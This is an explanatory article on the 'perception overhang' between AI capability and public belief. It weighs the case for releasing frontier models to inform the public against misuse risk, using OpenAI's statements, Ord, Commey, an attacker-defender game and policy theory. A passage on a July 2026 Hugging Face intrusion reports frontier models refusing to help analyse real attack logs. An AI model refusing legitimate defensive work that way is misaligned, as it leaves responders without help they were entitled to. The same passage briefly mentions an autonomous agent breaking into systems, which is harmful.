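# Perception overhang and the case for releasing AI models to keep the public informed

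## What is a perception overhang?

A perception overhang is the gap that exists when artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do more than a group of people believes they can. It opens when the systems improve but people still judge them by an older version, a free app they tried once, or hearsay. The term is rare. Writers on AI policy more often use "perception gap", though some of them mean something else by it.

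The idea matters because a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must decide several times a year who may use a frontier model they have just finished. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company releases a model when it makes it usable by people outside the company, and withholds a finished model when it keeps it from general use, whether or not it announces that the model exists. OpenAI has defended early release partly by arguing that people learn what AI is by using it. The decision has been political as well as commercial since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022.

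### Actual capability minus believed capability

For a group *g* at a time *t*, the gap is

G(g, t) = C(t) − B(g, t)

where C is what the best existing systems can do and B is what the group believes they can do. A positive G is a perception overhang. At zero the group has it right, and a negative G means that the group overestimates AI. Both the group and the date belong in the definition. "People underestimate AI" names neither, and nobody could test it.

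Capability differs from task to task, though, so the subtraction only works for one task at a time. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of office work in which each task has a probability that the AI will do it correctly. An extension of the model lets workers hold mistaken beliefs about AI capability. The gap for one task is then the true probability minus the probability the worker believes.

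The paper's default numbers show how such a gap can leave a worker worse off. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success gains her 8 units and failure loses her 6. Suppose doing the job by hand takes 2.5 units of effort, and she can't check the AI's output. Working by hand is then worth 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0, while handing the job over, which takes no effort, is worth 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1. But if she believes the AI succeeds only 50% of the time, she values handing over at 1.0 and keeps working by hand. She would make the same choice at any estimate below about 57%. Someone watching her work can therefore tell that her estimate is low but not how low, so data on AI use are a poor measure of what people believe about AI.

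Pollsters can measure B by asking people what they believe. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* (2026), a July poll of 1,110 US adult citizens, 33% thought AI was better than humans at questions that require complex reasoning and 28% thought it was worse. Repeating this poll over time would be useful, but it can't be used to determine G because the question doesn't specify which AI or which humans. To measure G properly, researchers would ask a group to predict how a named model will do on a fixed set of tasks, and then run the model on those tasks.

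C is uncertain too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that any measurement of current capabilities depends heavily on which evaluations exist, and that there are no common standards for measuring how much AI adds to what a person can do. A test can also miss an ability that nobody thought to look for, in which case the measured gap is smaller than the real one.

### What it is not

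The closest related concept is the capability overhang, meaning abilities that existing models or hardware already allow but that nobody has yet drawn out or used. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied the term to OpenAI's model GPT-4 in March 2023 because, he wrote, neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything the model could do when they released it (quoted in Willison 2023). OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses the term in a more economic sense, for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them.

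OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) gives an example of unused ability. Among people who actively used the company's paid business product each month, 14% had never used its reasoning feature, which lets the model work through a problem at length before it answers. Some of them may not have known what the feature could do, in which case they had a perception overhang as well. Others may have known but had no need of it. A perception overhang can also exist without unused ability, for example if a company's engineers use a secret model to its limits every day while everyone outside the company remains unaware of it.

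OpenAI has a commercial interest in getting people to use its product more. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the company talked about such a gap to avoid admitting that it lacks clear product-market fit. If he is right, many people who don't use AI have correctly judged how useful it is to them, and the usage data don't show that they are mistaken.

A perception overhang is also different from disagreement about whether AI is good or bad. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 73% of AI experts and 23% of the US public expect AI to have a positive effect on jobs. But a person who expects AI to take her job may rate its abilities higher than an expert who welcomes it. The two are easy to confuse because researchers use similar words for both. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues,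 2024) compares the opinions of 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts across 71 scenarios. Its "gaps" are differences between these two sets of opinions, neither of which measures what AI systems can do.

G is negative when people overestimate AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate how much AI helps on simple tasks. In its experiments, as many as 54% of participants used AI when they had to find another word for "enjoy", although almost nobody had said that they would. Hype also contributes to overestimation. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a report chapter chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, argues that the current enthusiasm is perhaps most people's first introduction to AI and that they lack the tools to judge the claims they hear.

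Much hype, however, is about the future. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) lists predictions such as the loss of half of all jobs within a decade. Someone can believe that prediction uncritically and still not know that today's systems write working software. Overestimating future AI does not cancel out underestimating current AI, and an average over all tasks would hide both errors.

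### Three meanings of "awareness"

People who say that release makes the public "aware" of AI can mean at least three things.

The weakest form of public awareness is having heard of AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 96% of U.S. adults had heard or read at least a little about AI, and 48% a lot, though about half did not use chatbots. Awareness of particular uses is less even. Communications of the ACM reported on a survey of 3,513 British adults in which 61% had heard of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, while 18% knew that AI might help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits.

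A more demanding meaning is knowing what current systems can do, which is the B in the formula. People can hear a great deal about AI without knowing this. For example, someone can follow the news about chatbots for years and still picture the chatbot of 2023.

The last meaning is knowing that other people know. Game theorists call the full version common knowledge, in which everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Policy may depend on common knowledge because a legislator needs her colleagues' votes to pass a bill. Suppose she has privately concluded that AI systems are far more capable than the public debate assumes. If she thinks her colleagues regard the subject as science fiction, she will expect to lose credibility and gain nothing by speaking up, so she waits. Her colleagues may be waiting for the same reason. The legislature could therefore do nothing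 even if every member had an accurate picture of AI.

Political scientists have studied this problem in climate policy. In *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (2017), Mildenberger and Tingley used six opinion surveys in the United States and China to examine what people think others believe. They argued that when political action burdens the individual and brings benefits only if a group acts, people's willingness to take part may depend on what they think others believe. It is reasonable to infer that AI policy works the same way, but their evidence is about climate.

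Campaigners on AI risk have acted on it. One stated aim of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, was to "create common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. The campaign group ControlAI took the same approach with lawmakers. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes meetings with more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. By February 2026, according to ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, over 100 parliamentarians had backed the campaign and more of them were speaking openly. This is the group's own account of its success, and AI was in the news throughout, so the briefings were not the only cause. Still, a public list of supporters shows a hesitant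 member that she would not be alone, which a private briefing cannot do.

A popular app might do the same on a far larger scale. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by January 2026. Each user could assume that most people they knew had seen something similar, though what they had all seen is a separate question.

### What each form of access lets an outsider see

A company can give outsiders different degrees of access to a model. It can offer an API (application programming interface), which lets developers use the model from their own software. It can also release open weights, which means publishing the model's numerical parameters for download.

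| Form of access | Who can use the model | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Developer API | Programmers and the firms they work for | How the model performs on any test a developer cares to run; the wider public sees only the products that developers build |
| Free app | Anyone with a phone or a browser | How the free version behaves in ordinary conversation |
| Paid tier | Subscribers | What newer models and more powerful tools can do, given a task hard enough to show it |
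| Limited partners | Organisations that the company picks | Whatever the partners and the company decide to report |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nearly everything about the model's behaviour, including how it changes after outsiders retrain it |
| Internal use only | The company's own staff | Nothing at first hand; announcements, leaks and accidents |

Limited access falls between release and withholding. It is closer to withholding in what the public learns, because most people must rely on others' accounts of what the model can do.

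The difference between free and paid access is larger than it looks. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, had described two groups who talk past each other. One group had tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and remembered the silly mistakes. The other used the latest models in programming tools and watched them reorganise an entire codebase in an hour. Willison (2026) noted in April that ChatGPT's voice mode, when asked for its knowledge cutoff, gave April 2024, which marked it as an earlier-generation model. Users who laughed at its mistakes judged that system correctly but underestimated the best models.

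Paying for a newer model does not guarantee that people will notice the improvement either. Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, because developers can train models on automatic feedback. A subscriber who asks for help with emails may see little change from one model to the next. So a release can reach hundreds of millions of people and still leave most of them with an outdated picture of what AI can do, which each of them now assumes everyone else shares.

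### Whose beliefs matter

The debate often concerns the public, legislators and officials. The public matters because it votes and because its mood limits what politicians will attempt. Legislators and officials matter because they write and apply the rules, often before much evidence exists. *The California Report* adopts the phrase "evidence dilemma" for their position, in which they must weigh the benefits and risks of imminent advances without a large body of research. Their views need to be measured separately from the public's. Researchers have done so, as in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which covers surveys from 2022 and 2023, but questions about impact and regulation give only indirect evidence of what officials think the systems can do.

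A perception overhang can exist even among experts, whose beliefs other people adopt, because experts do not all see the same things. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* contrasted a typical manager, for whom AI is a better search engine, with an Anthropic employee who spends all day with systems that improve as she watches. The large AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on future models months ahead. An academic outside those companies may therefore understand the technology thoroughly but be out of date on the newest models.

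The dispute over release begins with that head start. In February 2023, in another passage that Willison saved, Clark complained that the future was "locked up in a datacenter"; he was writing about an unreleased music-generating model. On one view, withholding models sets the public up for a shock. The systems improve out of sight while public beliefs about them stay the same. When a launch or an accident finally reveals the gap, the public and its representatives correct years of error in a few weeks and legislate in alarm. On that view, regular releases would have let them learn the same things gradually.

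The rival claim is that release causes the political shock. On this view, a gap in belief can remain harmless for years until a company releases a striking product to millions of people at once. A more cautious company would have prevented the shock, or at least delayed it. Both claims fit the order of events around ChatGPT, in which a long period of progress that few people noticed was followed by a popular launch and a burst of political attention.

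## How does the argument for release as a warning run, and who makes it?

OpenAI uses the argument for regular releases to justify iterative deployment, its policy of releasing successively stronger models so that society can adapt step by step. Defenders of the policy usually put the argument in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has six premises:

1. People judge AI by the systems they can use.
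2. When companies withhold better models, people's beliefs go out of date.
3. The gap later closes abruptly, because a company releases the model, someone leaks it, a rival brings out an equivalent or an accident reveals it.
4. Governments make worse policy after an abrupt correction than after a gradual one.
5. Regular releases close the gap gradually.
6. Releasing a model now does less harm than it avoids.

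The first five premises are empirical. Researchers can compare what people believe about AI with what they have used, and the laws that follow sudden changes of opinion with those that follow gradual ones. The claim about worse policy also depends on a standard of good policy, which people disagree about. Someone who wants strict rules for AI may welcome a sudden alarm that produces them. The last premise is partly empirical and partly a judgement about how to weigh different kinds of harm, such as a cyberattack this year against a badly drafted law in three years.

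It helps to write that comparison as an inequality. Releasing now is worthwhile if

M < p × s × L

where M is the extra harm from releasing now rather than later, p is the probability that the gap would otherwise close abruptly, L is the harm from the bad policy that would follow, and s is the share of that harm which early release prevents. Suppose an abrupt correction is 50% likely and early release would prevent 40% of the damage. M must then be less than a fifth of L. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument is more demanding than it sounds, because every doubt about the other premises shrinks the right-hand side.

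The argument also depends on whether people need to use a system to judge it. If they could learn as much from test results or a demonstration, the argument would support publicizing those rather than releasing the model.

### What OpenAI and its chief executive have said

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave one of the clearest versions in January 2023, less than two months after the launch of ChatGPT. According to the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he told Connie Loizos that the most responsible course was to introduce AI "very gradually", so that people, institutions and policymakers could learn early what it can and can't do, rather than to "drop a super powerful AGI in the world all at once". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman used education as his example. People were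 already arguing about academic integrity because of ChatGPT, and he thought it better for society to begin such arguments over a weak system than to face, a few years later, whatever the whole industry had built by then.

The following month OpenAI made the argument company policy in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). It wrote that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and downsides of AI for themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. The company wanted to minimise situations in which society has only "one shot to get it right".

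Informing the public was one of several reasons OpenAI had for releasing its models. It also wanted to learn from running its systems in the real world, since most expert predictions about AI had been wrong and planning "in a vacuum" was difficult. It expected wider access to bring more research, more benefits and less concentrated power. These other reasons would have been enough for OpenAI to release its models even if nobody learnt anything about AI from them, so we can't tell from its releases how much weight it gave to warning people.

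In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, from March 2024, Altman credited the strategy with getting the world to take AGI seriously before it had to make rushed decisions, although he admitted that the releases still felt like leaps. This comes closest to the claim that abrupt correction makes worse policy, but it is only an assertion. Altman himself gave some evidence against it in the January 2023 interview, when he said COVID had shown that society can adapt to massive changes faster than he would have thought. He still preferred a gradual path because he expected the economic impact of AI to be so large.

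His account of ChatGPT's reception is better evidence that people judge AI by what they can use. By his estimate, developers had been able to use the underlying model through OpenAI's API for about ten months before the launch, and he had assumed that enough people had tried it. Either too few had, or the public had learnt nothing from those who did. OpenAI kept urging developers to build a chat product, and when nobody quite did, it built one itself.

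The claim that regular releases close the gap gradually assumes that the technology itself improves gradually. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) objected that OpenAI relied far too heavily on continuous progress. He thought AI had already gone through several sudden phase changes, that more were coming, and that many current trends in AI behaviour would reverse once capabilities were sufficient. If he is right, years of experience with weaker models could leave people confident about the wrong things. A user who has learnt, correctly, that weaker chatbots make silly mistakes and wait for instructions may be less prepared for a system that does neither than someone with no expectations at all.

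The strategy won over some people who had doubted it. In an online discussion among AI safety researchers in November 2023, an OpenAI employee, who disclosed the job as a conflict of interest, wrote that the field had been too pessimistic about gradual release and should learn more from the mistake. The employee thought that the more seriously people take AGI, the more seriously they take the risks of AI, and inferred that that year's wave of interest in regulation would not have been feasible before ChatGPT. Another participant, who had thought the strategy obviously foolish, was no longer sure. A third agreed that letting the public use models was valuable but doubted that it had to happen in small steps, and suggested that OpenAI should have held ChatGPT back until GPT-4 was ready.

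These second thoughts deserve some weight, because most of the people who had them had no stake in OpenAI and were admitting an error. But they were impressed that ChatGPT had alerted governments to AI, and it did so through the kind of sudden shock that gradual release is supposed to prevent. Someone can think the launch was good for AI policy without accepting any of the reasoning about gradual correction.

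### Ord's argument about hidden models

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a similar worry without defending release. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) asked what would happen if companies put much more of their computing power into inference (running a model to produce answers) and used the results to train better models. A company might let its current model reason at length about each problem, train a new model to reach the same answers without the long reasoning, and repeat the process with the new model.

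DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learnt in this way. Within 72 hours of training, it could win by 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Ord did not know whether the method would work for language models, and he thought it might stall quickly. If it did work, a company could greatly improve its best models without anyone outside knowing. The European Union's AI Act would not necessarily reveal these models, because the oversight attached to its computing threshold applies only when a company deploys the model.

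The public and policymakers could not try such models, so Ord expected the Overton window, the range of policies people regard as acceptable, to stay where it was. This would lead to less regulation, and then to a more abrupt shock when the company deployed its best system. Ord explains the steps about stale beliefs and sudden correction more explicitly than OpenAI does, but his evidence is no better, because he assumes that people who try a model will change their minds about policy.

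Altman and Ord also worried about different harms. Altman feared that decisions would be rushed once the pressure was on, while Ord feared that governments would do too little beforehand. Both could happen, with years of inaction ending in a hurried law. But a campaigner who fears inaction will view a sudden wave of attention more favorably than one who fears panic, so the two may disagree about whether a given launch did good.

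Ord proposed disclosure as the remedy. He thought it would be very valuable to require companies to reveal what their systems can do now and what greater capabilities they plan to build next. He also considered a scenario in which the first human-level systems cost so much to run that few people can use them, which would leave time to study them and demonstrate them to world leaders before they transform society. Neither disclosure nor demonstration involves giving the public access, so a person can accept the whole argument about stale beliefs and sudden shocks and still oppose release, provided that officials will believe what they read or see demonstrated.

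### Did OpenAI invent the motive afterwards?

One sceptic in the November 2023 discussion asked whether anyone at OpenAI had given waking up the public as a reason for its release schedule, or whether this was a rationalisation of what the company had already done. The reply quoted the passage from *Planning for AGI and beyond* about giving policymakers time to understand AI and regulate it, and cited Altman's public calls for regulation.

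That answers the strongest form of the charge, since OpenAI had stated the motive nine months before anyone in that discussion credited the company with success. Altman said something similar elsewhere in 2023. *Sam Altman on GPT-4, ChatGPT, and the Future of AI*, a set of listener's notes on his first interview with Lex Fridman, records that he welcomed more government attention to AI and wanted to make mistakes while the stakes were low.

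A weaker form of the charge still holds, because all of these statements were made after ChatGPT launched and so can't show why OpenAI launched it. Altman did say in January 2023 that the company had been acting on this principle since it released GPT-3 nearly three years earlier, but he said this in hindsight too.

Altman's surprise at the reaction to ChatGPT is more informative. In the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he said that the step from the earlier models to ChatGPT should have been predictable and that he wanted to work out why he had misjudged it. OpenAI is unlikely to have planned the launch as an alarm if its chief executive expected a calm reaction. His surprise is also consistent with a sincere belief in gradual release, because he thought he was taking another small step. It seems most likely that OpenAI meant to get people used to AI, and that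 the idea of release as a wake-up call came later, once the launch had had that effect.

A bad motive would not make the argument unsound, but it would help predict what a company will do. A company that releases models mainly to make money, and says afterwards that it was informing the public, will probably keep releasing them after the balance of harms has changed.

### Gradual release does not require rapid research

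The harm from releasing now includes any harm from speeding up AI progress. This was Scott Alexander's main concern in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), his blog response to the company's document. He accepted for the sake of argument that society adapts better to a series of weaker systems. He pointed out that this implies releasing one model, waiting until society has fully adapted to it and researchers have learnt all they can from it, and only then releasing the next. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. He wrote that nobody thought society had even partially adapted to any of them.

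On this view, speed is harmful because it leaves less time to prepare. Alexander was thinking of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their makers intend. In the year to early 2023, the forecasting site Metaculus moved its estimate for the arrival of superintelligence from around 2043 to 2031, which cut the time the researchers could expect to have from twenty years to eight. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, and OpenAI can't have been responsible for the whole change. But legislators need time as much as researchers do. If a launch informs them and also brings dangerous systems several years closer, they may end up less prepared than before.

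Alexander tried to supply the reasoning that OpenAI had left out, and came up with three arguments for speed:

- Developers who care about safety may have a lead over those who don't. They should keep it for the period just before AI becomes dangerous, when there will be more useful systems to study, rather than spend it now by slowing down.
- If researchers find the easy improvements in software now, later progress will depend on computing hardware, which grows slowly and is hard to hide.
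- A frightening but limited accident would do more good five years before the arrival of really dangerous systems than five months before. Going faster now might lengthen that interval.

The last of these is about a warning shot, an event that shows a danger clearly enough to change behaviour before the worst harm occurs. It is the closest to the argument for release because it also relies on people seeing something for themselves while there is still time to act.

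He doubted all three. Leads in AI had not lasted. At least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's, and small start-ups soon matched its image generator, DALL-E. The alignment researchers he had spoken to already had as much work as they could handle with existing systems. He also argued that the plan works only if companies become far more careful once the stakes rise and governments respond sensibly to a crisis. He compared OpenAI's document to a statement from ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

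Alexander's objection is sound, but it applies to the pace of research more than to release. A company could slow its research and still release each model as it was finished, or work at full speed and release nothing. Research and release are harder to separate in practice, because sales of one model help pay for the next and a popular launch pushes rivals to hurry. OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment, and wrote that slowing down might be important to give society time to adapt. Altman had told Loizos in January that OpenAI would hold back its technology for much longer than people would like. In these statements, neither OpenAI nor Altman specified how long a pause should be or what would show that society had adapted.

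The case for withholding is also weaker because competitors caught up quickly. If a rival will offer something similar within months, withholding a model delays the harm by only those months. But early release also informs the public only those months sooner, so its benefit shrinks along with its harm.

### Whom does withholding delay?

Misuse is the other large drawback of early release. Altman said in January 2023 that his main short-term worry was an "accidental misuse case" involving a very powerful system. How much harm a release adds depends on who would have obtained a similar capability anyway. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models this mathematically.

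In the model, a laboratory has finished a dual-use system, one useful for both attack and defence. If the laboratory restricts access, sophisticated adversaries such as states and organised criminals might steal the system, train a copy on its answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent. Many defenders are small organisations or volunteers who maintain software, and they have few such options. Opportunistic attackers have hardly any and depend on easy public access.

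Each group *i* acquires a substitute at a constant rate λᵢ, so that its average wait is 1/λᵢ years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. Restriction on these assumptions delays the defenders about four and a half months longer than the attackers it is aimed at. If the system has usefulness *q* to a group, the expected capability that immediate release adds at a date *t* years later is

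q × e^(−λᵢt)

because e^(−λᵢt) is the probability that the group would still have had no substitute. After one year this comes to 39% of *q* for the sophisticated adversaries and 50% for the defenders. For opportunistic attackers, whose rate is close to zero, it is nearly 100%.

Releasing a model to warn the public works only if the warning reaches almost everyone, but giving almost everyone access helps opportunistic attackers the most. Restricting access to a few selected organisations would exclude those attackers, but most people could not then try the model for themselves.

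Commey compared four policies on a scale of social welfare. With the baseline numbers, the best policy was to give selected defenders the model first and publish its weights with safeguards 1.72 years later, which scored −1.067. Publishing the safeguarded weights at once scored −1.112, keeping the model under controlled access −1.459, and publishing it with minimal restrictions −1.955. Across 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs, immediate release with safeguards came first in 43.6%, giving defenders the model first in 31.3%, and controlled access in 18.3%. Controlled access came first in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest quarter.

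These percentages depend on ranges that Commey chose for illustration, and they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, the share for controlled access rose to 32.3%. "Release" in Commey's model means publishing weights. A public chatbot is closer to what Commey calls controlled hosted access, because the company can monitor and withdraw it, so the downsides of releasing an app like ChatGPT are smaller than those the model assigns to open release.

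The model also leaves out the value of what the public learns. Suppose that value were constant each year from the date of release. By a rough calculation at the paper's discount rate of 0.35, about 0.035 units a year would be enough for immediate release with safeguards to overtake the 1.72-year delay. That is roughly a tenth of the yearly benefit that Commey already assigns to safeguarded release. A modest value for public learning could therefore change how long a company should wait, though a shorter delay might still be better than immediate release.

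Some of the real waiting times may be short, because anyone able to run an open-weight model can soon do what the best closed models did months before. Commey reports a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that, on cybersecurity tasks, leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025. The finding doesn't show how quickly a particular criminal group or hospital would gain these capabilities, which is the waiting time used in the model.

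Restrictions can also hamper defenders. In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's response team first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis, which covered more than 17,000 recorded events, with an open-weight model on its own machines. Commey does not conclude that publishing more models would have prevented the break-in.

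### What a head start for defenders is worth

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use a three-player game to study the order in which people get access to a new AI model. An AI laboratory first decides when defenders and attackers will each get the model. The two sides then race, in one-week rounds, to fix or exploit a set of software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a working exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw and write, test and ship a patch, which users then take about nine more weeks to install.

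Each step succeeds in a given week with a probability that depends on the AI model in use, so the expected duration of a step is one divided by that probability. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the weekly probabilities are 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for writing an exploit. An attacker therefore needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The same sum for each case, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the older model, gives these expected times for a single flaw:

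| Who has the newer model | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

The attacker is ahead when both sides have the same model, whether old or new. The defender is ahead only with a head start on the newer model. Releasing that model to everyone widens the attacker's lead from about a week and a half to three weeks, because the model is especially good at writing exploits.

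The full game also allows attackers to work backwards from a published patch. In this version, Landolt and colleagues found that the laboratory's best choice was to give defenders the model about 168 days before anyone else. That reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. When they varied the probabilities to allow for uncertainty, giving defenders some head start was best in 80% to 95% of trials.

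The exact number of days means little because Landolt and colleagues took their probabilities from five simulated security experts, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and chose the penalty for delay themselves. They also assumed that no attacker obtains the new model, or an equivalent, before the public does. Commey's model drops that assumption and calculates the probability that selected defenders finish deploying their protection before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute and before public release. That probability is about 58% with Commey's baseline rates and a window of 168 days. If adversaries found substitutes four times a year on average and defenders took two years to deploy, the defenders would finish first only one time in nine, even with an unlimited window.

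The advantage of going first is more credible than any of these figures, because it follows from the defender's longer list of tasks. It also means that advocates of release should compare early public release with giving the model to defenders now and to everyone else some months later. OpenAI instead contrasted gradual release with dropping a very powerful system on the world all at once, which makes early release look attractive. If defenders get the model first, the public learns what it can do about half a year late, which is a small loss if the aim is to prepare people for changes that take years.

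### The capability level at which release should stop

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment shifted, but it did not name a level of capability at which this would happen. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since adopted safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which Landolt and colleagues describe as points beyond which a model needs additional safeguards or must not be deployed. These thresholds are based on danger and don't establish when it outweighs the value of informing people.

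A defensible line is that releasing a model to inform the public becomes unacceptable once the model, with the safeguards it would actually have, could enable someone without specialist skills to cause mass casualties or lasting damage to essential services. The exception is when an equivalent is already freely available, since withholding the model would then protect nobody. Below this line, society can repair most of the harm from release, as it can the harm from hasty legislation, so it makes sense to weigh one against the other. Above it, the potential harm from release far outweighs the harm from a bad law, because a legislature can amend the law but mass deaths are permanent.

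An advocate of release might reply that bad policy could also be irreversible if it leaves the world unprepared for a catastrophe. This is possible, but people can learn that a model is dangerous from disclosure or a demonstration, as Ord proposed, without getting the means to do the damage. General access to such a model would be the better choice only if people learned very little from those methods.

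ChatGPT in 2022 was far below this line, while Claude Mythos Preview was much closer to it. According to Landolt and colleagues, the AI Security Institute found it to be the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser before its public release. A simulation is easier than a well-defended network, so the intrusion result does not put the model over the line, but it is a good reason to give defenders access first and to test the safeguards against people trying to bypass them.

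The form of release also matters. A company can monitor a hosted app, tighten its safeguards and switch it off. It can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, and skilled users can remove the safeguards from those weights. A company should therefore judge a hosted app by what the model does with its safeguards working, and open weights by what the model does without them.

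## Why do beliefs about AI change in jumps?

The argument for early release rests on the assumption that people correct outdated beliefs about AI abruptly. This isn't obvious, since most people hear something about AI every week and could revise their opinions gradually. Political scientists have spent decades explaining why the public and its representatives seldom revise their opinions this way on any subject, and most of their explanations are about attention rather than information.

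### Policymakers have more information than they can use

From the late 1950s, the dominant view was that governments make policy by slightly adjusting last year's decisions. In 1993 the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones instead proposed punctuated equilibrium, in which long periods of stability end in bursts of rapid change. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes how they explained the stability by a "policy monopoly", a settled arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and which institutions deal with it. Policy can change quickly once the monopoly breaks down.

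Before ChatGPT, AI policy in the United States was something like a monopoly, with a narrow focus on economic concerns and a reliance on experts from industry and government. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) analysed 63 federal documents on AI from 2016 to 2020. The documents often mentioned ethics, but nearly all the events and statistics they cited concerned economic benefits or competition with other countries. They also frequently called for public participation, yet most of their concrete recommendations relied on those experts. An official who thinks of AI mainly as a source of growth will follow figures on investment and skilled workers, and could easily miss a sharp improvement in what the models can do.

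*A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) explains how such neglect leads to jumps. Interest groups, think tanks and government agencies supply far more information than any policymaker can use, and people focus on one or two indicators and ignore the rest. If they responded rationally, they would take a weighted average of all the information, with more weight on the reliable sources, and small changes in the world would lead to small changes in policy. Instead, their errors build up until they can no longer ignore something, and then they scramble to catch up. For example, US policymakers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, but treated the matter as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse came out.

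Jones and Baumgartner tested this account on budgets. If policymakers averaged many signals, yearly changes in spending would follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. US federal spending from 1947 to 2003 had too many tiny changes and too many enormous ones to fit that curve. A simulation with 10,000 random values for each of five indicators gave a bell curve when all five had equal weight. When one indicator had 80% of the weight and the others 5% each, the results bunched in the middle with more extreme values at the edges, as the real budget changes did.

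They then simulated a government that is slow to react. In each period it receives a random signal. If the signal plus the backlog from earlier periods exceeds a threshold, the government responds in full. Otherwise it responds only in part, and the rest joins the backlog. Kurtosis measures how much rare extremes dominate, and is 3 for a normal distribution. In one example from Baumgartner's lecture slides, with a threshold of 3 and a 40% response below it, the signals had a kurtosis of 3 and the government's responses had a kurtosis of 371.

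Signals in this simulation are as likely to be negative as positive, so a backlog can shrink by itself. AI capability has mostly gone up, so the backlog is more likely to grow until something forces a correction.

According to Baumgartner, the threshold depends on how many problems the agenda has room for and how many are already on it. The same advance in AI might get attention in a quiet month but not during a war. He also expects governments to overreact once they cross the threshold, because they feel a need to "do something" but don't know how much. His example is a member of Congress who responded to a pornography scandal at the National Science Foundation by proposing to cut its budget by $1.5 billion. His argument supports the claim that abrupt corrections produce bad policy, though an anecdote about one proposal is weak evidence.

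The evidence from budgets is also more about governments than about beliefs. A budget must get through committees and votes, and Jones and Baumgartner attribute part of the pattern to these obstacles. *The Nonlinear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017) stated that scholars had not yet substantiated the claim that the jumps are caused by how governments process information. *Stability and change in the public’s policy agenda* (Yildirim, 2022) still found little empirical work on the cognitive side of the theory. So it is well established that spending changes in jumps, but less certain that people's beliefs do.

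There is some evidence that public attention to AI spreads to politicians. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million public Twitter messages on AI with 1,477 from members of Congress, from 2017 to 2019. Public discussion of AI in general and of its economic effects predicted later attention in Congress, but discussion of its ethics did not. Schiff warns that the method can't firmly establish causation, and the data end three years before ChatGPT. Still, the results suggest that a launch that excites the public will get politicians talking about AI too, though perhaps not about its dangers.

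### Focusing events and policy windows

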